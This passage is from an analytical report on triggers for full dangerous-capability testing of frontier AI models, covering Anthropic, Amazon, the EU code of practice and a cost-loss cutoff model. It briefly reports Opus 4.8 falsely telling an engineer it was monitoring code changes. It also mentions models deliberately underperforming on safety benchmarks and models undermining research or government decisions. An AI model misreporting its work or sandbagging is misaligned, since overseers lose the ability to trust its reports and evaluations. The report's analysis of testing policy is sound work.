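3. A model that is no better at those skills than a model below the threshold is also below it.

If all three premises hold, Anthropic would have learned little about the threshold from red-teaming and uplift trials. The third is nearly true by definition, if "those skills" covers everything relevant. The first is a judgement that Anthropic calls uncertain, because it does not know how much Mythos Preview could speed up people who already have the expertise.

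The second premise needs evidence, and Anthropic's use of it looks circular. Anthropic cites the premise as its reason for running only automated tests, then cites those tests as support for the premise. This is harmless if Anthropic would have brought the experts back after a surprisingly high score, but it doesn't name a score that would have led it to do so.

The argument is weakest for chemistry, because Anthropic did no chemical red-teaming of Opus 4.8. It relied instead on what red-teamers had found with Mythos Preview, and on Opus 4.8 doing no better than that model overall on the biology tests or on one organic chemistry evaluation.

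### How well the scores support it

Anthropic published 21 biology scores for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview leads on 16, Opus 4.8 leads on two, and they tie on three. Many of the 21 scores come from parts of the same test, so they are not independent evidence. The table shows the main scores.

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory knowledge | 0.470 | 0.574 |
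| Long virology task 1 | Planning how to obtain, design and make a virus | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same, in another exercise | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RNA design, best sequence | How well the best proposed sequence works | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA design, median sequence | How well a typical proposed sequence works | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | Putting test sequences in the right order | 0.786 | 0.768 |
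| RNA prediction, top 5% | Ordering only the most promising sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Virus shells, reasoning only | Predicting which altered shells will assemble | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The 0.104 gap on the Virology Capabilities Test is probably real. If Anthropic used all 322 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.028, and the gap is 2.7 times its own standard error of about 0.039.

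Opus 4.8's lead in RNA prediction is much less secure. In this test, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model receives a small set of measurements of how well various RNA sequences work, with little information about what the sequences do. It has two hours to find the pattern, rank unseen sequences and propose better ones. The prediction score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the true one. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology since 2018, and Opus 4.8's prediction score was above their 90th percentile.

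Each model made eight attempts, so the standard error of the difference between their averages is half the standard deviation of a single attempt. A lead of 0.018 would therefore be at least two standard errors only if that standard deviation were 0.018 or less. Anthropic gives no standard errors, but a spread that small would be surprising for an open-ended task.

Anthropic replies that the overall ranking matters little in practice, because a laboratory would make only the top-ranked sequences. It therefore added a score for the top 5%, on which Opus 4.8 does no better than chance. That score deserves some suspicion because Anthropic introduced it alongside an awkward result. Anthropic also scores each model on its own top 5%, so a model that filled that group with uniformly excellent sequences would have little left to put in order. The score for the best design has neither problem. Anthropic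 had used it in earlier system cards, and Mythos Preview leads on it.

Opus 4.8 also outscored Mythos Preview on a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. It succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the test can't show which model is better. Anthropic does not use the test for threshold decisions.

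Opus 4.8 won one of nine ordinary life-science evaluations, tied one and lost seven. Overall, the results support the second premise well for the skills Anthropic tested.

### Gains from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

The comparison with Mythos Preview is about levels, while comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, released six weeks earlier, shows how differently several measures can change in one update. Anthropic called the new model "a modest but tangible improvement" in its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

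| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat rating | 1,494 | about 1,479 | −15 | none |
| General capability, Anthropic's index | 154.1 | 155.5 | +1.4 | 158.3 |
| General capability, Epoch AI's index | 157 | 160 | +3 | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 50% | 47% | −3 | 57.4% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | +5.7 | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: steps achieved, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | +1.79 | 9.90 |
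| Firefox: attempts producing a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | +7.6 | 70.8% |

The chat rating for Opus 4.8 is the least reliable number in the table, because it comes from LM Market Cap, a model-tracking site that gives no date for it. It is more certain that Opus 4.8 rates below Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Neither version of Opus 4.8 is in the top fifteen on Arena's board of 22 November, so neither can be above 1,493. Opus 4.7 has 1,494 points, or 1,501 with high reasoning effort, and Opus 4.6 is two points higher in each case. A second Arena table, which shows vote counts but not model names, has four other Anthropic entries with the same price and text-length limit as Opus 4.7, rated from 1,474 to 1,490. Both versions of Opus 4.8 are probably among them.

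A 15-point drop would mean that voters choose the newer model about 48% of the time. The drop is small, but a rule that called for testing after a *rise* in chat rating would not have triggered tests of Opus 4.8. Even a rise would have come too late to trigger tests before release, because Arena added the model to its text leaderboard nine days after release.

General capability scores, by contrast, rose. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ranked Opus 4.8 first on its Intelligence Index with a score of 61.4, which was 4.1 points above Opus 4.7. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 scored 56% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, compared with 32% for Anthropic's April release.

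The fall in virology is only about ten questions out of 322, well within chance variation. It may also reflect refusals, since Anthropic's results are for the final model with safeguards unless otherwise noted, and the biology section has no such note. The cautious reading is that virology knowledge stayed the same while mathematics improved a great deal.

Opus 4.8's best RNA designs were modestly better than those of Opus 4.7 but worse than those of Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, both released in February. Opus 4.6 was also closer to Mythos Preview than Opus 4.7 or 4.8 was, on both the median design and the ordering of top sequences. A developer who compared Opus 4.8 only with its immediate predecessor could mistake a partial recovery for progress beyond all earlier models.

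Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on three of four hacking tests. It produced a full Firefox exploit in 22 of 250 attempts, compared with three for Opus 4.7. The share of attempts that got at least partway, by taking control of part of the processor's working memory, rose from 35.2% to 68.8%. Opus 4.8 did not improve on OSS-Fuzz, where a model must find a flaw itself before exploiting it. Opus 4.7 came within one grade of a working exploit on three OSS-Fuzz targets, while Opus 4.8 did not get that far on any.

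Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as an upgrade in software engineering, using tools as an agent, and knowledge work. That emphasis roughly fits the model's gains in exploiting software and lack of gains in virology, though Anthropic doesn't offer it as an explanation.

### Amazon's Nova Premier

Amazon's models show the same unevenness within a single area of danger. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) compared Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, with its predecessor Nova Pro on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions and two tests of laboratory procedure. In ProtocolQA, a model chooses the correction that would fix a laboratory protocol containing a deliberate error. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find the error in such a protocol and explain it in its own words.

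| Test | Items | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 82% | 84% | 2 | 1.3 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 63% | 66% | 3 | 0.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 34% | 48% | 14 | 2.1 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | 10% | 23% | 13 | 7 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the two models' errors as independent. Since both models answered the same questions, the real standard errors are probably somewhat smaller. The knowledge gains could still be due to chance, although Krishna and colleagues call them reliable. For BioLP-Bench, the calculation understates the standard error, because the 800 items are variations on only 11 protocols.

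Part of the contrast arises because WMDP scores had less room to rise. The contrast remains after adjusting for this by comparing the odds of a right answer, which rose by about 15% on WMDP biology, 80% on ProtocolQA and 170% on BioLP-Bench. A developer who ran only the knowledge questions would have seen little change, even though the model had become much better at spotting why an experiment would fail.

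The pattern was reversed in computer security. Nova Premier answered clearly more security questions than Nova Pro did, but solved no more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Krishna and colleagues conclude that knowing more about security did not make the model a better attacker.

That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because Amazon's content filters were running during the challenges. In one challenge, they stopped the model just before it wrote the final attack code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that in others the model held back because of its safety training, although it had the technical knowledge to continue. If they are right, the flat score partly reflects filtering and safety training rather than skill. METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, found no sign of hidden ability there, but noticed that filters were active and recommended repeating some probes without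 them.

Forty challenges are also too few to detect small or moderate gains. If Nova Pro had solved eight, Nova Premier would have needed to solve about 16 for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights graded Nova Premier's answers to 120 biology prompts for Amazon. The model answered 78 of them directly, and the specialists rated those answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. They judged that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold. Krishna and colleagues report no such grades for Nova Pro, so the gain from one model to the other can't be calculated. The gain in chat rating can't be calculated either, because Arena's leaderboard lists Nova Pro but apparently not Nova Premier.

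### What a stronger model's results cannot rule out

Anthropic based its case for lighter biology testing mainly on inexpensive biology tests and did not cite a chat rating. It could not have compared chat ratings anyway, because Mythos Preview has none.

A general capability score did influence Anthropic's decision about automating AI research. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on its index, and carried over its earlier finding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. The index supports this only weakly, because Anthropic computed the new score from 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, and the 2.8-point gap to Mythos Preview is smaller than the error of about 4 points that it later gave for Mythos 5. The company had better evidence from daily use. Its staff flagged faults in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions. In one session, Opus 4.8 repeatedly told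 an engineer that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running. Anthropic gave this experience the most weight and concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

Comparing a new model with a stronger one that has passed the full evaluation is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves several gaps. The most obvious is that the weaker model may be better at a skill the quicker tests don't cover. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview in almost every area Anthropic tested, but models in the same family switched ranks on RNA design, and Nova Premier's procedural skill rose sharply while its knowledge scores hardly changed.

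Test scores also don't measure how a model behaves with someone who depends on it. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in code unmentioned. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences that the novices may not have known to question. A model with less knowledge of virology that flagged its own mistakes might be more useful to such people than a more knowledgeable one. This is speculation, but an uplift trial could test it.

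Access also differed. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to everyone, so an equal capability would reach far more potential attackers. When Anthropic assessed the risk of the model itself misbehaving, it accounted for this wider access by adding two routes to harm that general release made possible. The model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. For biological misuse, Anthropic relied on its safeguards.

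The stronger model's result can also become outdated. Both models did better on the RNA task when they could read eight of Mythos Preview's earlier reports and had 24 hours instead of two. If people learn to get more out of Mythos Preview than Anthropic's testers did, the finding that it is below the threshold may no longer hold, and in that case neither would the finding about Opus 4.8. Small errors can also accumulate if a developer compares each new model with one that was only lightly tested. Comparing every model with the last fully tested one avoids this.

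Finally, the method works only when the company already has a more capable model to compare the new one with. A company training its most capable model yet, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, needs another basis for deciding whether to run the full evaluation.

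## What company policies and European rules use as the trigger

Anthropic decided how thoroughly to test Claude Opus 4.8 by comparing the model with one it had already assessed, and its written policy relies on a similar comparison. European rules start from the amount of computing used to train a model, and they relax some duties when its benchmark scores show no advance on an older model. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the European rules use a chat rating as a trigger.

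### Anthropic's calendar and its judgement of capability

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its first trigger is the time since the last report. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it offers to the public and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by misbehaving in high-stakes work or by automating research.

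The second trigger depends on Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic releases a model between reports and considers it "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

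Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", and the policy doesn't tie this judgement to a capability index or benchmark. This lets staff act on any kind of evidence, including the early signs in training that made them cautious about Mythos Preview, but it leaves the decision to the company that wants to release the model. A model can also improve greatly at one skill without becoming significantly more capable overall, as Mythos 5.1 did at writing exploits. Hacking is a particular gap because the policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

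Neither trigger strictly requires a full evaluation. A Risk Report must include capability evaluations, but Anthropic chooses which ones, so it could give Opus 4.8 only automated biology tests without breaking its own rules. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument about risk rather than a fixed set of tests.

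Anthropic once promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. In a February entry in its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It is easier to tell that a model is better than Opus 4.5 than to tell whether it could replace a research team, so this trigger could work even while the threshold was in doubt.

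### The older rule: a fourfold rise in compute, or six months

Anthropic's earlier policy, in its October 2024 version, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, or after six months' worth of improvements made to models after their main training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

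At ninefold annual growth, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months (log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years), so the six-month limit would usually come first. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold rise would take less than four months, and the compute limit would come first.

The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval, because the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. Some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. A trigger that requires tests too often can therefore make each evaluation less reliable.

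The original policy also called for a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests would stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold rise in effective compute. The next assessment would come after a fourfold rise. But Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. This is a serious problem for any rule based on a multiple of compute, because the right multiple depends on how quickly danger rises with compute, and Anthropic could not measure that. When the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it replaced the compute rule with the regular Risk Reports.

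OpenAI and Google DeepMind both began by tying tests to growth in effective compute. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning. In their 2025 revisions, both companies put more weight on early-warning tests, which are automated or otherwise fairly quick tests of a specific danger. Reaching a score set in advance triggers a closer look.

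### A rate of progress as grounds for a safety decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a general rate of progress. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. The new rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research.
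- Automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally rose ninefold a year, it would have to rise 81-fold. Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising by about 15 points a year, would have to rise by about 30.

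A general score is at best a proxy for skill at hacking or biology. Here, part of the danger is fast general progress itself, which a general index measures more directly. But the second condition depends on why progress has sped up, which the index cannot show.

METR's May review of Anthropic's February report had already found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

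The next Risk Report came out in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version acknowledged a significant speed-up "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

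The difference matters only because the policy sets its threshold at exactly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

METR based that review on a larger investigation, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They saw data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. The table shows the main estimates, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

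| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

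The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and well above the threshold, so the index alone cannot show whether progress has doubled. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move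 faster.

Outsiders who relied on released models could have reached a different conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that public scores alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had interpreted its earlier slope ratio the same way. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

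On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true, since the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

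The distinction affects Anthropic's obligations under the policy. The company must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. A determination about the overall trend does not identify such a model. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind.

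This is the clearest case of a general measure of progress supporting a formal safety decision, but it doesn't show that the measure would work for other dangers. The words "or expect" also allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, before it had a finished model with a full set of scores.

### Europe's compute line and the place of benchmarks

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

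Developers can estimate the total before training starts. A common approximation for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. No chat rating or benchmark can give such early notice, because both need a model that already works.

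Training compute also correlated strongly with hazardous biology knowledge among the open models that Ren and colleagues studied. But it does not reflect the effects of filtering the training data or of using more compute to run the finished model.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based partly on capability.

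Benchmarks have a secondary role in the EU AI Act. The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include benchmark and evaluation results and the model's reach. A high benchmark score can therefore help bring a model under the systemic-risk rules even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, but no score does so automatically.

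California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act also use training compute to define the models they cover. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces both laws partly to company policies like Anthropic's.

### When the European code requires testing

By default, a provider that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. It must do another if its earlier case that the risks were acceptable is seriously undermined, for example by further training, new tools, a larger computing budget for running the model, a serious incident or a better test. The provider need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

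The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's development and use. Providers choose the trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to run the model, or the tools it can use. Poor results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

Public leaderboards appear in the code only in a list of ways to monitor a model after release, alongside user feedback and rewards for reporting faults. A provider could therefore re-examine a released model because of a surprising chat rating, but the code does not require providers to use chat ratings.

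For a full assessment, testers must try as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as a relevant attacker would, and must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

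### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code relaxes some requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one, if the older model qualifies as a *safe reference model*. To qualify, the older model must either have gone on the market before the Commission published the code in 2025, or have passed a full assessment and had the report delivered to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the older model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

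A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The benchmarks must be up to date. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
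- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and the provider has no other good reason to think that it has increased.

A general score alone cannot satisfy the second condition. If Mythos 5 had been the reference model, Claude Mythos 5.1 would have failed the condition for cyberattacks because it scored far higher on ExploitBench. The code applies the test to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks.

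Meeting the conditions spares a provider several duties:

- It need not have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release.
- It need not give independent evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk.
- If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider need not update its report to the AI Office every six months.
- It need not publish a summary of that report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

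The provider itself still has to assess the new model before release. The relief mainly removes outside scrutiny, so a mistaken comparison is less likely to be discovered. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete everything it had skipped.

Whether a newer model passes depends heavily on what counts as a "negligible margin of error". Suppose two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks. With no margin, the newer model would pass, meaning it didn't outscore the older one on any benchmark, only about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10). If the provider ignored differences of up to two standard errors, the newer model would pass about 79% of the time (0.977^10).

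That wide margin can also hide a real gain. If the newer model were truly two standard errors better on one of the ten benchmarks, it would still pass about 40% of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, two standard errors are about 8 percentage points, more than half of the improvement in the best score between April 2025 and April 2026. Under the code, providers are to allow for such uncertainty with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but the code doesn't specify how wide.

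The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the margin. Amazon's Nova Premier barely improved on Nova Pro on hazardous-knowledge questions but was much better at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A provider that used only the knowledge questions could have called Premier similarly safe for biology. The third condition should prevent this if the provider already knows about the difference, but not if nobody has looked for it.

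### Vanschoren's two triggers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes two triggers for strict testing of a model. One is high general capability, measured by ordinary benchmarks. The other is evidence from safety benchmarks that the model could cause specific harms, such as helping with a cyberattack or manipulating people. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

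He argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. It may reason well enough to help with an attack, or have harmful tendencies that a general score does not measure. The risk also depends on how people use it and how many people do. On this view, a model is dangerous if it can do enough harm in a particular setting.

Vanschoren gives no example of such a model, but Reflection's comparison of 13 downloadable models supports him. All 13 beat the expert reference score on laboratory knowledge of dangerous viruses, although several were well behind the leading models in general ability. A trigger that applied only to frontier models would have missed most of them.

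Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren would divide testing into two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model would be run on a set of cheap capability benchmarks and some quick tests, possibly using simulated conversations, for manipulation and loss of human control. A model that scores below a set capability level and raises no warning in the quick tests would normally need no further testing.

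The second tier covers models above that level and models meant for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general score. Models in this tier take targeted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Vanschoren also considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable, because fixed tests can miss unexpected behaviour and skilled attackers may find ways around them.

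The two tiers weaken the argument for having two triggers. A model that is good at virology but mediocre overall might never get the biology tests, because the first tier checks only for general capability, manipulation and loss of control. The exception for high-risk uses would apply if the developer sold the model for laboratory work, but not if it were an ordinary chatbot whose training data happened to contain a lot of virology. Adding short biology and hacking tests to the first tier would close much of this gap with little extra work.

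Vanschoren describes many safety benchmarks as immature and narrow, and warns that developers could game them or have their models deliberately underperform on them. He suggests that a group of experts review the benchmarks and thresholds about every six months.

### How the triggers compare

The table sets these triggers beside the chat rating. The entries on cost and gaming are judgements from the evidence rather than measurements.

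| Trigger | Cost | Timing before release | Ease of gaming | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Almost none | Known before training starts | Hard, though a developer can stay just under the line | Misses the effects of data filtering and later improvements; covers ever more models |
| Elapsed time | Almost none | Fixed in advance, but unrelated to releases | Hard | A risky model can appear between dates; short intervals rush the testers |
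| Judgement that a model is significantly more capable | Low | Available before release | Easy, because the developer decides | Has no agreed measure; can overlook a gain in one skill |
| Early-warning tests of a specific danger | Hours to days | Available during development | Moderate, through easy tests or weak elicitation | Tests become too easy; knowledge may not mean practical help |
| Comparison with a fully assessed model | Days | Available before release | Moderate, through the choice of benchmarks | Misses untested skills; offers no relief for a developer's strongest model |
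| General rate of progress | Low for the index, high for finding the cause | Needs several models, or a forecast | Moderate, through the choice of benchmarks and baseline | Doesn't identify a specific danger; wide margin of error |
| Chat rating | Almost none for the developer | Often after release, though developers can enter models early | Easy | Rewards style and agreement; seldom tests dangerous skills |

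Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. Its general score gave no clear reason to test it more thoroughly than Mythos 5, but an automated test of exploit writing would have revealed the change within days.

Biology has no equally useful quick test, because the best downloadable models get nearly the same scores on knowledge tests, and laboratory trials take weeks. If a full biology evaluation were required only after a clear early warning, it might come too late, which is an argument for keeping a fixed date by which one is due.

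## How a cheap score could decide when full testing is due: a worked example

A developer that uses a cheap score to trigger full evaluations has to decide how high the score can go before a full evaluation is worth the cost. Weather forecasters have a standard tool, the cost-loss model, for the similar choice of whether a frost forecast justifies protecting a crop. It needs little change to fit AI testing.

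### The rule

Let C be the cost of a full evaluation, and L the loss if a model crosses a danger threshold and nobody notices. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets out the four possible outcomes for weather warnings. For AI testing they become:

| | Model has crossed the threshold | Model has not crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the full evaluation | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
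| Developer skips it | Miss: costs L | Correct rejection: costs nothing |

If p is the chance that the model has crossed, skipping the evaluation costs pL on average and running it costs C. Testing is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

p > C/L

This assumes that a full evaluation always catches a crossing, and that the developer then averts the whole loss at no further cost. Both assumptions are generous. A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a full evaluation can miss a crossing. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws at first, but 71% in a single attempt after other testers gave it better tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent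 difficulties of current testing.

### A model with a predicted score of 0.66

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 0.80 on a hacking test scored from 0 to 1, and predicts from a new model's chat rating that it will score 0.66. The errors in past predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. A full evaluation costs $500,000, and failing to detect a model that crosses the threshold costs $100 million. These figures are invented, except that 0.66 is the 2025 Cybench forecast by Pimpale and colleagues and 0.08 is the error in their backtest.

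- The threshold is 0.14 above the prediction, or 1.75 spreads. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so p is about 4%.
- Skipping the evaluation would cost 4% of $100 million, or $4 million on average. Running it costs $500,000, so the developer should test.
- C/L is 0.5%. A bell curve has 0.5% of its area more than 2.58 spreads above the middle, and 2.58 × 0.08 is about 0.21. Testing is therefore due for any model with a predicted score above 0.80 − 0.21, or about 0.59.

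This cutoff is far below the threshold, so most models tested under it will not have crossed the threshold. But the best published Cybench result at the end of 2025 was 82%. Given the forecast, a developer that tested only when it expected a score above 0.80 would have skipped the evaluation, while one following the C/L rule would have run it.

Nobody knows L precisely, but the cutoff is not very sensitive to it. If L were $1 billion, the cutoff would fall from 0.59 to 0.54, and at $10 billion it would be 0.49. A higher testing cost raises the cutoff. Axios reports that accurate benchmarks of security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive because larger tests use more computing. At $5 million per evaluation, the cutoff would be 0.67, and the model in the example would fall just below it and not be tested.

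When testing is due also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own share, say 5%, would set L at $5 million and skip testing until the chance of a crossing reached 10%, which corresponds to a predicted score of about 0.70.

Imperfect testing raises the cutoff too. If an evaluation catches 80% of crossings, and the safeguards that follow avert half of the loss from those it catches, testing averts only 40% of the total loss. The limit on p becomes C/(0.4L), or 1.25%, and the cutoff rises to 0.62. The higher cutoff would save the developer money because it would test less often, but it would not make people safer. For the model at 0.66, an expected loss of $2.4 million would remain after testing.

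At very high predicted scores, the evaluation may add little. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two limits that doctors can use. Below the lower one they neither test nor treat, and above the upper one they treat without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a test is useful only if its result could change whether the patient is treated. A model with a predicted score of 0.85 has a 73% chance of having crossed. If an evaluation that misses one crossing in five then rated it safe, the chance would still be about 36%. The developer would probably want strong safeguards whatever the result, and could apply them immediately.

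### The spread matters more than the costs

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed residuals. C, L and the threshold stay the same.

| Assumption about residuals | Chance of crossing at a predicted 0.66 | Testing is due above |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.70 |
| Spread of 0.08 | 4% | 0.59 |
| Spread of 0.12 | 12% | 0.49 |
| Spread of 0.16 | 19% | 0.39 |
| Spread of 0.08, but one release in 100 scores a further 0.30 higher | 5% | 0.50 |

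Doubling the spread from 0.08 to 0.16 lowers the cutoff by 0.21, about twice as much as multiplying L by a hundred. Replacing the chat rating with a general capability score would help only slightly. That score's error in the same backtest was 0.068, which gives a cutoff of about 0.62.

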